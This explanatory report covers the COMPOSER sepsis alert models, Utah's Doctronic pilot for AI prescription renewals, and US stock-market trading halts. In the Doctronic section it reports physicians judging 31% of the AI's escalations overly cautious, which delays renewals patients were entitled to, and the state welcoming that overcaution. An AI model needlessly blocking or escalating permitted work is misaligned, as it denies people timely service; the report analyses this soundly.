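An 85% fall in false alarms is hard to reconcile with another result in the same comparison. Before the change, 23.0% of the intensive care alerts were correct. If false alarms fell by 85% and true alarms held steady, that share should have risen to about two-thirds, but it rose only to 24.3%. Either COMPOSER also lost many true alarms, or the two measures count alarms differently. The baseline network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old results, so the fall cannot be attributed to abstention alone.

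Some of the remaining false alarms may have been useful, because about half concerned patients who, within 72 hours, had a suspected infection or another serious problem, such as needing a ventilator.

### Deaths before and after

UCSD began using COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. When a patient's score passed the threshold, the next nurse to open the chart saw an alert listing the main factors behind the score. The nurse could reply that no infection was suspected, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. There were about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse, and nurses chose to notify a doctor in response to more than half of them.

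Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, compared 5,065 septic patients from the 23 months before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. After the launch, 9.5% of patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without COMPOSER. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) corresponds to about 22 deaths avoided.

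Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The rest of the difference, more than half, depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. That prediction is reasonable, because the five months ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes are worse in winter. The model also adjusted for age, other illnesses, Covid infection and how busy the departments were. But a modest error in the prediction would remove much of the estimated benefit.

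Mortality fell significantly at the "safety-net" hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay, but did not change significantly at the more specialised one. Boussina and colleagues did not randomise patients or departments, and they had no comparison group from the same months because all their emergency departments were using the model. They also did not study patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics because of a false alert.

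Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the study cannot show that abstention contributed. The departments introduced abstention along with the risk score, the alert to nurses, staff training and months of attention to sepsis. No group of patients had the same model with the conformal test turned off. Abstention mostly affects patients without sepsis, whom the study left out, so its benefit to septic patients would have to be indirect. For example, nurses might respond more readily to alerts if fewer of them were false. That is plausible, since the time to antibiotics was shorter when nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately, but a good alert without abstention could have the same effect.

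A trial could separate the two by running the same model in every department and switching on the conformal test in random order. Critical Care Reviews describes a sepsis alert trial with this kind of design, SCREEN, in which wards at five hospitals switched in stages from hidden to visible alerts. SCREEN used a simple bedside score instead of a learned model.

No randomised trial of COMPOSER appears to have followed. By 2024, however, it was running in all of the health system's emergency departments, according to Brooks, a medical journalist, and the developers planned to extend it to admitted patients. In *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025), other researchers used its scores to sort patients into "possible" and "probable" sepsis. The same health system published a trial of AI in sepsis care in June 2026, but the trial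 tested software that assesses the quality of care, not COMPOSER.

### Sending doubtful cases to a language model

The successor, COMPOSER-LLM, automatically checks more information in some uncertain cases. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) divides the risk scores into three bands. The system sends an alert for scores above 0.75 and none for scores below 0.5. For scores in between, where most alerts had been false, a language model reads the doctors' notes and scan reports before any alert is sent.

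The language model does not make the diagnosis. It answers narrow questions, such as whether the notes mention low blood pressure or a cough, three times each, and the majority answer counts. A separate calculator then ranks severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. For each disease it multiplies how common the disease is by how often each of the signs found occurs in it:

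P(disease | signs) ∝ P(disease) × P(sign 1 | disease) × P(sign 2 | disease) × …

The system sends an alert only if sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the language model has found grounds to suspect a bacterial infection. The original COMPOSER sent alerts at scores of 0.6 and above, so the new system has less authority between 0.6 and 0.75, where the score alone is no longer enough. But it can now also send alerts for patients who score between 0.5 and 0.6.

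The team ran the system on 754 live emergency visits in May and June 2024, without showing the alerts to staff. COMPOSER alone caught 70.8% of septic patients, and 25.1% of its alerts were correct. Adding the language model raised the share of correct alerts to 58.2% without changing the share of septic patients caught. False alarms fell from 34 to 8.6 per 1,000 patient-hours. In an earlier test on past records, simply asking the language model whether the patient had sepsis caught only 34.4% of septic patients. That model was Mixtral 8x7B, which is far weaker than current ones, so the result may not hold today.

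These figures somewhat overstate the system's performance. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis was ranked first. If sepsis was ranked third for a non-septic patient, the alert was therefore not counted as a false alarm. The test also included only patients whose score had passed 0.5 at least once, so it left out septic patients whom COMPOSER always scored low or never scored.

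However, two doctors on the team reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so a doctor would probably have wanted to know about those 31.

The cost rule justifies an automated second look at lower levels of doubt than a handover to a busy doctor, because the second look uses so few resources. The system used the language model only about ten times a day. But the language model cannot start until someone has begun writing notes, which may delay the alert. It also cannot help patients whom the conformal test rejects as indeterminate, because it takes over when a score is middling and these patients have no score.

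### What to do with an indeterminate patient

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that it was "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. In the departments that Boussina and colleagues studied, an alert appeared only when a score passed the threshold, so neither kind of patient triggered one. A nurse relying on alerts alone could not have distinguished "probably not sepsis" from "no assessment".

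Showing nurses every indeterminate result would interrupt them too often. At the 2021 rates, an emergency department with 20 patients would have about three indeterminate results an hour. The baseline network sent about 3.4 false alarms an hour, and COMPOSER cut that to about 0.8. Alerting someone to each indeterminate result would bring the total back up to nearly four. Silencing repeat messages about the same patient would help, but most of the messages would still concern people without sepsis. Yang and colleagues also warn that too many uncertain predictions could overload clinicians.

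Shashikumar and colleagues suggest sorting indeterminate patients by how much data is missing and by what their risk score would have been. For example, a patient with few recent results might need another blood test, while one with a full but unusual record might need a doctor's attention. Clinicians would then have a next step to take when a patient is labeled indeterminate. This matters because good predictions don't automatically benefit patients, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (2026) concludes from a review of sepsis prediction systems. A later section discusses how clinicians respond to cases that software refers to them.

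The developers also propose using the indeterminate label to decide when to update the model. If the share of indeterminate patients rises over weeks or months, the hospital's patients, equipment or record-keeping may have changed. Tracking this share doesn't require establishing who had sepsis, which is slow and expensive. The 2022 launch instead relied on a dashboard that tracked the typical value of each input, along with checks of the model's accuracy every two weeks. A fall in accuracy below a set level would trigger retraining, but this had not happened when Boussina and colleagues published their results.

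## Utah's trial of prescription renewals by AI

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that gives software more authority than COMPOSER, which can only send alerts. In the pilot, Doctronic, a New York start-up, uses AI to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. The plan is for the AI eventually to send renewals to pharmacies without a physician's prior approval. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the pilot the first state-approved program in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions about renewals.

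State law normally reserves decisions about prescription renewals for licensed clinicians. Since 2024, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to suspend state rules while a company tests a product. The terms for Doctronic are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", the published copy carries signatures from October 2025.

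### From request to pharmacy

Suppose a man in Utah is running out of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. Doctronic must first tell him that he is dealing with AI, how it will use his data and where he can complain. After he creates an account and an outside service verifies his identity, he photographs his pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose. If it cannot read the label or match the name, it refuses the request and gives him an email address for technical support, without involving a physician.

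Next, the software checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If his doctor has since prescribed a different dose, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the AI asks what he takes the drug for, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects, new illnesses or new allergies. It also asks about his other medicines and whether he has had the recommended blood tests. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, a commercial database also screens for drug interactions.

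The AI then compares the patient's answers with clinical guidelines and either escalates the case to a physician or approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. An approved renewal reaches the pharmacy labeled as coming from an AI, and the pharmacist can refer it back to a Doctronic physician. MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* gives the price as $4. A clinician's name may still appear on the prescription, but the state has agreed not to discipline clinicians whose only part in a renewal is being the named prescriber.

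### Caps and escalations

Several fixed limits apply to every patient. The AI can renew only the 192 drugs on an agreed list, cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and can renew each drug only a limited number of times before the patient must see a clinician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

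How well the limit on drugs works depends on which drugs are on the permitted list. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. It also proposed requiring recent blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and on certain blood thinners. This requirement seems to conflict with the memorandum's statement that the list already leaves out drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring.

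The AI defers to a human whenever it escalates a case. Some triggers are simple, such as a newer prescription on Surescripts or a patient's request for a human. Others require the AI to detect that a case is complex or that a symptom may be a complication, so it may not escalate if it confidently misreads a symptom. The agreement mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" but does not specify them. For blood thinners, the memorandum proposed a stricter rule, under which a "yes" to any question about bleeding, certain neurological symptoms, interacting drugs or invasive procedures would send the case to a physician. That rule would leave less to the AI's judgement, but it would still depend on what the patient reports.

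The AI may also lack relevant information without detecting the gap. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but not that the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since, or that a doctor told the patient last week to stop taking it. A full medical record might show both. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered allowing renewals only for patients with an accessible record or a prior video appointment. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to provide access to their record or have a video appointment first, and document why any patient declines.

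Its reason was that a strict rule would shut out many of the people the pilot is supposed to help, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The memorandum also notes that pharmacists in most states can already give a short emergency refill from dispensing records alone. But it acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

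### How the AI's authority grows

The AI starts with little independent authority and gains more in phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review of AI renewals |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

Under the signed agreement, the physician review in the first row covers the first 250 patients, across all drugs. MedBound Times and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an essay on a commentator's site, instead report that physicians will review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The drug list has nine classes, so that would require 2,250 reviews.

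If each patient had one renewal, 250 patients and 192 drugs would average about 1.3 reviews per drug. Common drugs such as lisinopril would take up many of the reviews, and some rarer ones might get none before phase two. Good results on blood-pressure pills are weak evidence of how well the AI handles blood thinners, so counting reviews separately for each drug class would have been a better basis for expanding its authority.

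The agreement names measures for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for moving to the next. In April 2026, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) added that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in phase one before phase two begins. Officials must therefore use their own judgement to decide when phase two can begin.

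No rule automatically returns the AI to an earlier phase if its results worsen. The ClinGuard proposal, described in a later section, would do this. Utah can end the agreement at any time for any reason, but someone has to notice the problem and decide to act. Noticing it could take a while in phase three, when 90–95% of renewals are outside the monthly sample.

### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

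Other reports give the agreement rate as 97%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the difference. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of recommended renewals at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. No second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had accepted, so the second review could only raise the rate. The 91% figure is therefore the better measure of how often a physician agrees with the AI.

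The percentages are easier to interpret as counts. For every 1,000 requests, they imply roughly the following, using the first physician's opinion.

| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more information |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 |

The 87 requests that the AI escalated but physicians would have renewed are false trips. They make up 31% of escalations but about 12% of the 742 requests that physicians would have renewed. Each causes an unnecessary appointment and a delay, which matters if the patient has run out of pills. The 65 requests that the AI did not escalate but the first physician had doubts about are missed trips, if that physician was right. They are a quarter of the 258 cases in which a physician wanted more information, which is much less reassuring than 91% agreement. Counting only cases where both physicians had doubts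 lowers the 65 to about 22, and the share to about 10%.

Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would also mean more missed trips unless the AI gets better at telling the two groups apart. The state seems content to wait. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution that found the results "very reasonable", quotes the state's comment that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

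Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, although the state has since started an independent review. These physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed a question it failed to ask. A better test would have a physician interview some of the same patients without seeing the AI's notes.

### What a small sample can miss

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. A small sample could miss the most harmful errors, such as renewing a blood thinner for someone with internal bleeding, because they are probably rare. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk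 from its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at worst.

If reviewers find no serious errors in n cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The table applies this to three sample sizes. The last column shows the chance that reviewers would find none if the AI made a serious error once in every 1,000 renewals.

| Cases reviewed, no serious errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Chance of finding none if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
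|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

With one renewal per patient, phase one would probably miss an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and phases one and two together would have more than a one in four chance of missing it. At that rate, a service handling 100,000 renewals a year would make about 100 serious errors a year. The estimates for the two phases also assume that reviewers recognise every error they see and that the software stays the same. If Doctronic retunes the system after phase one, the earlier cases are weaker evidence about the new version. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, has raised a similar concern about "scope creep", in which vendors make significant changes to a tool without the scrutiny the original received.

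Doctronic cites a study from before the launch in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 cases, but those cases were urgent-care visits, not renewals, and the company's founders were among the researchers.

### Objections and replies

Doctors' organisations objected to the pilot early. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend it. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment and that, without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that the state had not consulted them before the launch.

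The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, followed with a letter in June. The College argued that agreement rates alone cannot establish that the AI is safe to use independently, and that the renewals physicians questioned are a reason to keep physicians involved. It wanted evaluators to check whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, and whether it wrongly approves or denies refills. It also warned that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much, could inflate the agreement rates. It opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe, effective and fair.

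The state had told the board in April that it would not suspend the pilot, because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It also pointed out that it could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. That is a good answer for phase one, but the College mainly objects to what comes afterwards. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

Doctronic's main reply is that the present system also does harm. Matt Pavelle, its other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem arises because prescriptions are hard to get. In terms of Chow's rule, Pavelle is saying that deferral carries a high penalty. He may well be right, but the pilot has yet to measure how much of that harm an AI could prevent. The state reported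 on its status page that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

Renewals may also give physicians a chance to check on other health problems, a benefit that agreement rates don't measure. *JAMA Health Forum* published a commentary on the pilot in March, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary from Stanford Law School, notes that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for such checks. An AI could renew every prescription correctly and still leave those problems undetected for longer.

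Liability was also disputed. The College asked for clear lines of responsibility when a patient is harmed. Doctronic says the program carries malpractice insurance, but its terms of service included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting that clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

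### The pilot in late 2026

From January to September, patients made 2,317 refill requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. That is about a quarter at most, far below the 72% in the five-month results. The two percentages probably measure different things, since some requests may have ended at the identity check or involved drugs not on the list. Nonalgorithmic takes the request figures from company data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and KUER, a public radio station, published in October.

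About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October and could be extended once, by up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still available in mid-November, which suggests that the state granted the extension.

By October, Utah had also approved pilots by the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Nolla's AI may write a patient's first prescription for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). This goes beyond one of the basic limits on Doctronic's AI, which may only renew prescriptions. The results from Doctronic's first five months provide little support for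 such a step, because they concern drugs that a clinician had already chosen, and a physician checked every renewal.

### Federal rules on software that decides

Under US law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must work from medical information without analysing images or signals, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

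In phases two and three, Doctronic's AI would have difficulty meeting the last two conditions. A pharmacist is a health professional, but receives a prescription to fill, not a recommendation with reasons to assess. In phase one, a physician reviews the AI's work first, so its output is closer to the advice the exemption covers. Removing that review strengthens the case for treating the software as a device. If it is treated as one, the FDA could require evidence of safety and effectiveness, with the amount depending on the risk.

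The FDA seems unlikely to intervene for now. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Utah can waive only its own rules, and its agreement with Doctronic leaves the company subject to federal law and responsible for any federal permits it needs. The FDA could therefore still intervene, even if the state is satisfied with the results.

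## Trading halts in United States stock markets

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. A year later, the exchanges adopted rules that temporarily stop all share trading after a severe fall. The exchange IEX quotes the rules' stated purpose, which is to give investors more information, and more chance to assess it, "during times of extreme market movements".

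An exchange's computer matches each seller with whatever buyer is left, at the price that buyer offers. On an ordinary day, plenty of buyers offer prices near the last one, a condition traders call liquidity. In a panic, buyers can disappear within minutes, and the next trade may happen far below what anyone will think the share is worth an hour later. A halt removes the exchange's authority to match orders, which gives people time to find out whether news explains the fall and gives buyers time to come forward.

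Trading can also stop without a rule requiring it. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) quotes the presidential inquiry into the 1987 crash, which preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

### Finding a threshold

The exchanges have moved the first threshold down, up and down again.

| Year adopted | Fall that caused the first halt | Usual length |
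|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points on the Dow (then 12%) | 1 hour |
| 1997 | 350 points on the Dow (then about 5%) | 30 minutes |
| 1998 | 10% on the Dow | 1 hour |
| 2012 | 7% on the S&P 500 | 15 minutes |

The rule first halted trading on 27 October 1997, at 2:36 p.m., after the Dow fell 350 points. The market fell another 200 points after it reopened, and a second halt at 3:30 closed it for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, concluded that the thresholds were much too low. The first halt came at a fall of 4.54%, which the Dow had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the staff found little evidence of a shortage of buyers. The halt was a false trip, partly because the trigger was set in points. Such a trigger becomes more sensitive as the index rises, because each point is a smaller share of the total. The exchanges switched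 to percentages the following year.

The new 10% threshold was too high to halt trading during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. Some shares traded at one cent. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the first-level halt did not apply after 2:30. At about 2:45, a separate safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in a leading stock-index futures contract for five seconds, and share prices began to recover at about the same time.

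### How a market-wide halt works

The thresholds adopted in 2012 are still in force. The 2026 edition of Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions* lists three levels, all measured from the previous day's close of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. The third column below assumes that the index closed at 7,000.

| Level | Fall | Index value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
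| 1 | 7% | 6,510 | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 2 | 13% | 6,090 | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 3 | 20% | 5,600 | Trading ends for the day, whatever the time |

Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day. If the index falls 7% and keeps falling after trading resumes, the next halt doesn't come until the fall reaches 13%.

A central data processor calculates the three values each morning. From 9:30 a.m., when regular trading opens, it receives a new index value every second and compares it with all three. When the index reaches 6,510, the processor broadcasts a message to the whole market, and each exchange then halts trading in the shares it lists. More than 9,000 shares and funds stop trading, along with the options based on them.

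In March 2020, CME staff still halted index futures by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call, according to the MWCB Working Group. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts traded.

The rules were a pilot until March 2022, when the SEC made them permanent (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing*, 2022). Certain trading firms must rehearse a halt at least once a year, and NYSE Regulation announced a test for 11 April 2026 (*Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism*, 2026).

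### Price bands for a single share

Trading pauses in a single stock are far more common than market-wide halts. They come from rules called limit up-limit down (LULD), which the SEC approved after the Flash Crash. Each stock has an upper and a lower price band, set on either side of a reference price, and no exchange may execute a trade outside them. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the width of the bands.

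| Previous closing price | Large companies and actively traded funds | Other shares and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands double for the first group and for the cheaper shares in the second.

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For an S&P 500 share with a reference price of $40, the bands are 5 per cent below and above that price, at $38 and $42. If sellers lower their best offer to $38, the share enters a *limit state*, which lasts up to 15 seconds. Trading continues normally if, in that time, buyers take all the shares on offer at $38 or the sellers cancel their offers. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause everywhere it trades.

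In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states but 10,763 pauses (about 43 per trading day). The 15-second wait prevented a pause in about 89% of limit states.

The bands move only when the new five-minute average differs from the old reference price by at least 1%. If the average drops to $39.80, the bands stay where they are, but if it drops to $39, they become $37.05 and $40.95. A steady decline can therefore become large without causing a pause. A share that loses 1% a minute will usually be only 3% or 4% below its reference price, so it could fall by about 18% in 20 minutes without touching a 5% band. The market-wide rule, by contrast, depends only on the total fall since the previous close, regardless of speed.

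Neither rule stops a faulty program at one firm from sending orders. Limits inside the firm are meant to stop it, and a later section covers them.

### Reopening

Each stock resumes trading separately, through an auction. During the pause, the listing exchange collects orders without executing them. It then looks for the single price at which the most shares would trade.

NYSE's *Enhancement to Reopening Process after LULD Trading Pause* (2017) uses the example of a stock whose trading pauses at its lower band of $90, when its upper band is $110. The auction price must fall between $85.50, which is 5% below the lower band, and $110. In an invented set of orders for this auction, holders of 5,000 shares will sell at any price, holders of 2,000 want at least $86, and holders of 3,000 want at least $88. Buyers want 1,000 shares at up to $90, 3,000 at up to $88, and 4,000 at up to $86.

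| Price | Shares for sale | Shares wanted | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $88 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| $86 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| $84 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 |

The share reopens at $86, and everyone who trades in the auction pays or receives that price.

Suppose instead that the 4,000 buyers at $86 never appear, and the next buyers want 5,000 shares but will pay no more than $82. The price at which the most shares would trade is now $82, which is below the permitted range. The exchange extends the pause by five minutes and lowers the bottom of the range by $4.50, to $81. The extension is meant to attract orders on the other side, as the SEC explained when the exchanges proposed it. If no higher bids arrive, the share can reopen at $82. Each further failed auction widens the range by another $4.50. The share can therefore reopen at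 a much lower price, but only after anyone who thinks that price is a mistake has had several minutes to bid.

The process differs for shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), a designated trading firm runs the auction and may set the price by hand if conditions require human judgement. A share that has not reopened by 3:50 p.m. stays halted until the closing auction.

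### When funds lost touch with their holdings

An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of investments, often shares, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Trading firms normally keep the price of the fund's shares close to the value of the basket. If the basket is worth $100 per fund share and the fund's shares trade at $97, a firm can buy the fund's shares, sell the basket and keep the difference. To do this, it has to know what the basket is worth and be able to sell it.

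Markets abroad had fallen heavily before the New York Stock Exchange opened on 24 August 2015. Safeguards against a catastrophic sell-off kept nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds from trading at the open, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Fund prices fell rapidly and set off 1,278 trading pauses. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, a category made up mostly of exchange-traded funds, for an average of more than three pauses each. Some of the products traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, according to the SEC chair's remarks in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* (2015).

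The safeguards for shares and funds interfered with each other. When shares opened late, traders could not easily tell what the funds' holdings were worth, and each pause in a fund then blocked the purchases that would have closed the gap between its price and the value of its holdings. This cannot fully explain the disruption, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 was also extremely volatile that morning, although every Nasdaq share had opened on time. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause.

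An SEC research note reposted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* found that, between 9:30 and 9:45, more than 20% of S&P 500 companies hit lows at least 10% below their previous close.

The pauses also exposed a flaw in the rules for resuming trading. If the listing exchange could not reopen a share within ten minutes, other exchanges could resume trading it, possibly without price bands. Katten, a law firm, notes that the SEC's staff also pointed out that exchanges lacked a uniform approach.

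The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) sets out the main reform. A pause now continues until the listing exchange reopens the share, and nobody may resume trading without price bands. If a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening, other exchanges may resume trading after ten minutes, with bands three times the usual width for the first 30 seconds. The electronic exchanges adopted the widening auction range at the same time, and all these changes took effect in November 2017.

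An SEC advisory subcommittee wanted fewer pauses. It thought that reopening auctions attracted too few participants and, as Markets Media reported, suggested a two-minute monitoring period during which trading would continue. The exchanges kept the pauses. They later proposed, in the LULD Plan's twenty-third amendment, to put nearly all exchange-traded products in the group with 5% bands, but the SEC rejected the proposal in an order published in the Federal Register (2024).

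### Four halts in ten days

The market-wide rule did not halt trading again until March 2020, when Covid-19 was spreading and many economies were shutting down. It then did so four times, always at the 7% level.

| Date | Time of halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
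| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

At the SEC's request, the exchanges reviewed these events with advisers from six financial firms, including BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley. This MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three mornings with early halts, about as many shares traded in the opening and reopening auctions combined as in ordinary opening auctions in January, so the halts had not driven buyers and sellers away.

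The evidence that the halts calmed prices is weaker. The group measured how much quoted prices moved from one second to the next, and found that these movements shrank soon after trading resumed. It concluded that they returned to about January's level, but its detailed results show this only for exchange-traded products. For other shares, the movements shrank only to the level of other turbulent days that spring. Prices also tend to move more just after the opening, so some of the improvement might have come without a halt. In addition, the exchanges were evaluating their own rules.

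Two other studies also favoured the halts, with reservations. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes in an affected group with changes in a comparison group. It found that volatility and spreads (the gaps between the best buying and selling prices) rose immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' own trade group, announced its study in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. According to Investment Executive, the group found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts, but spreads widened. The wider spreads probably made trading just after a halt more expensive, even if the market as a whole benefited.

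The market-wide halts of March 2020 also tested the reopening rules adopted after August 2015. NYSE Arca and Cboe, where many funds are listed, widened the allowed price range when a reopening auction failed, but Nasdaq did not yet do so after market-wide halts. Trading in funds without the widening ranges was more likely to pause again within 5 or 30 minutes of reopening, though the funds on each exchange may have differed in other ways. Nasdaq has since adopted the same method.

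A halt threshold could also worsen the fall it is meant to stop. If traders expect trading to stop once the index has fallen 7%, they may rush to sell at 6%, as many observers think happened in China in January 2016 (see the next section). For this reason, members of the SEC's advisory subcommittee wanted in 2016 to return the first threshold to 10%. The MWCB Working Group found no sign of this "magnet effect" in 2020. It pointed out that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and that on the four halt days it fell well past 7% after trading reopened, so the market was not settling at the threshold.

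The first point is relevant but covers only one day. The second is little evidence for or against the magnet effect, which concerns selling before a halt. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left almost no time to observe a rush to sell. The 18 March halt is the best case to study, because the market slid towards the 7% loss that triggered it over about two hours.

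### Whether a falling price measures uncertainty

A price can fall sharply because traders don't know what a company is worth, or because they know that it is worth less. The 7% rule halts trading in either case. On 9 March 2020, traders were reacting to a worsening epidemic and a fall of up to 30% in the price of oil. On three of the four halt days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, which suggests that the halts had not interrupted a simple pricing mistake. The Flash Crash, in which prices recovered within minutes, was much closer to a pricing mistake, but it did not trigger a market-wide halt.

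The size of a fall is also a poor guide to whether it will exhaust liquidity, and that risk is the stated reason for the rule on steep falls.

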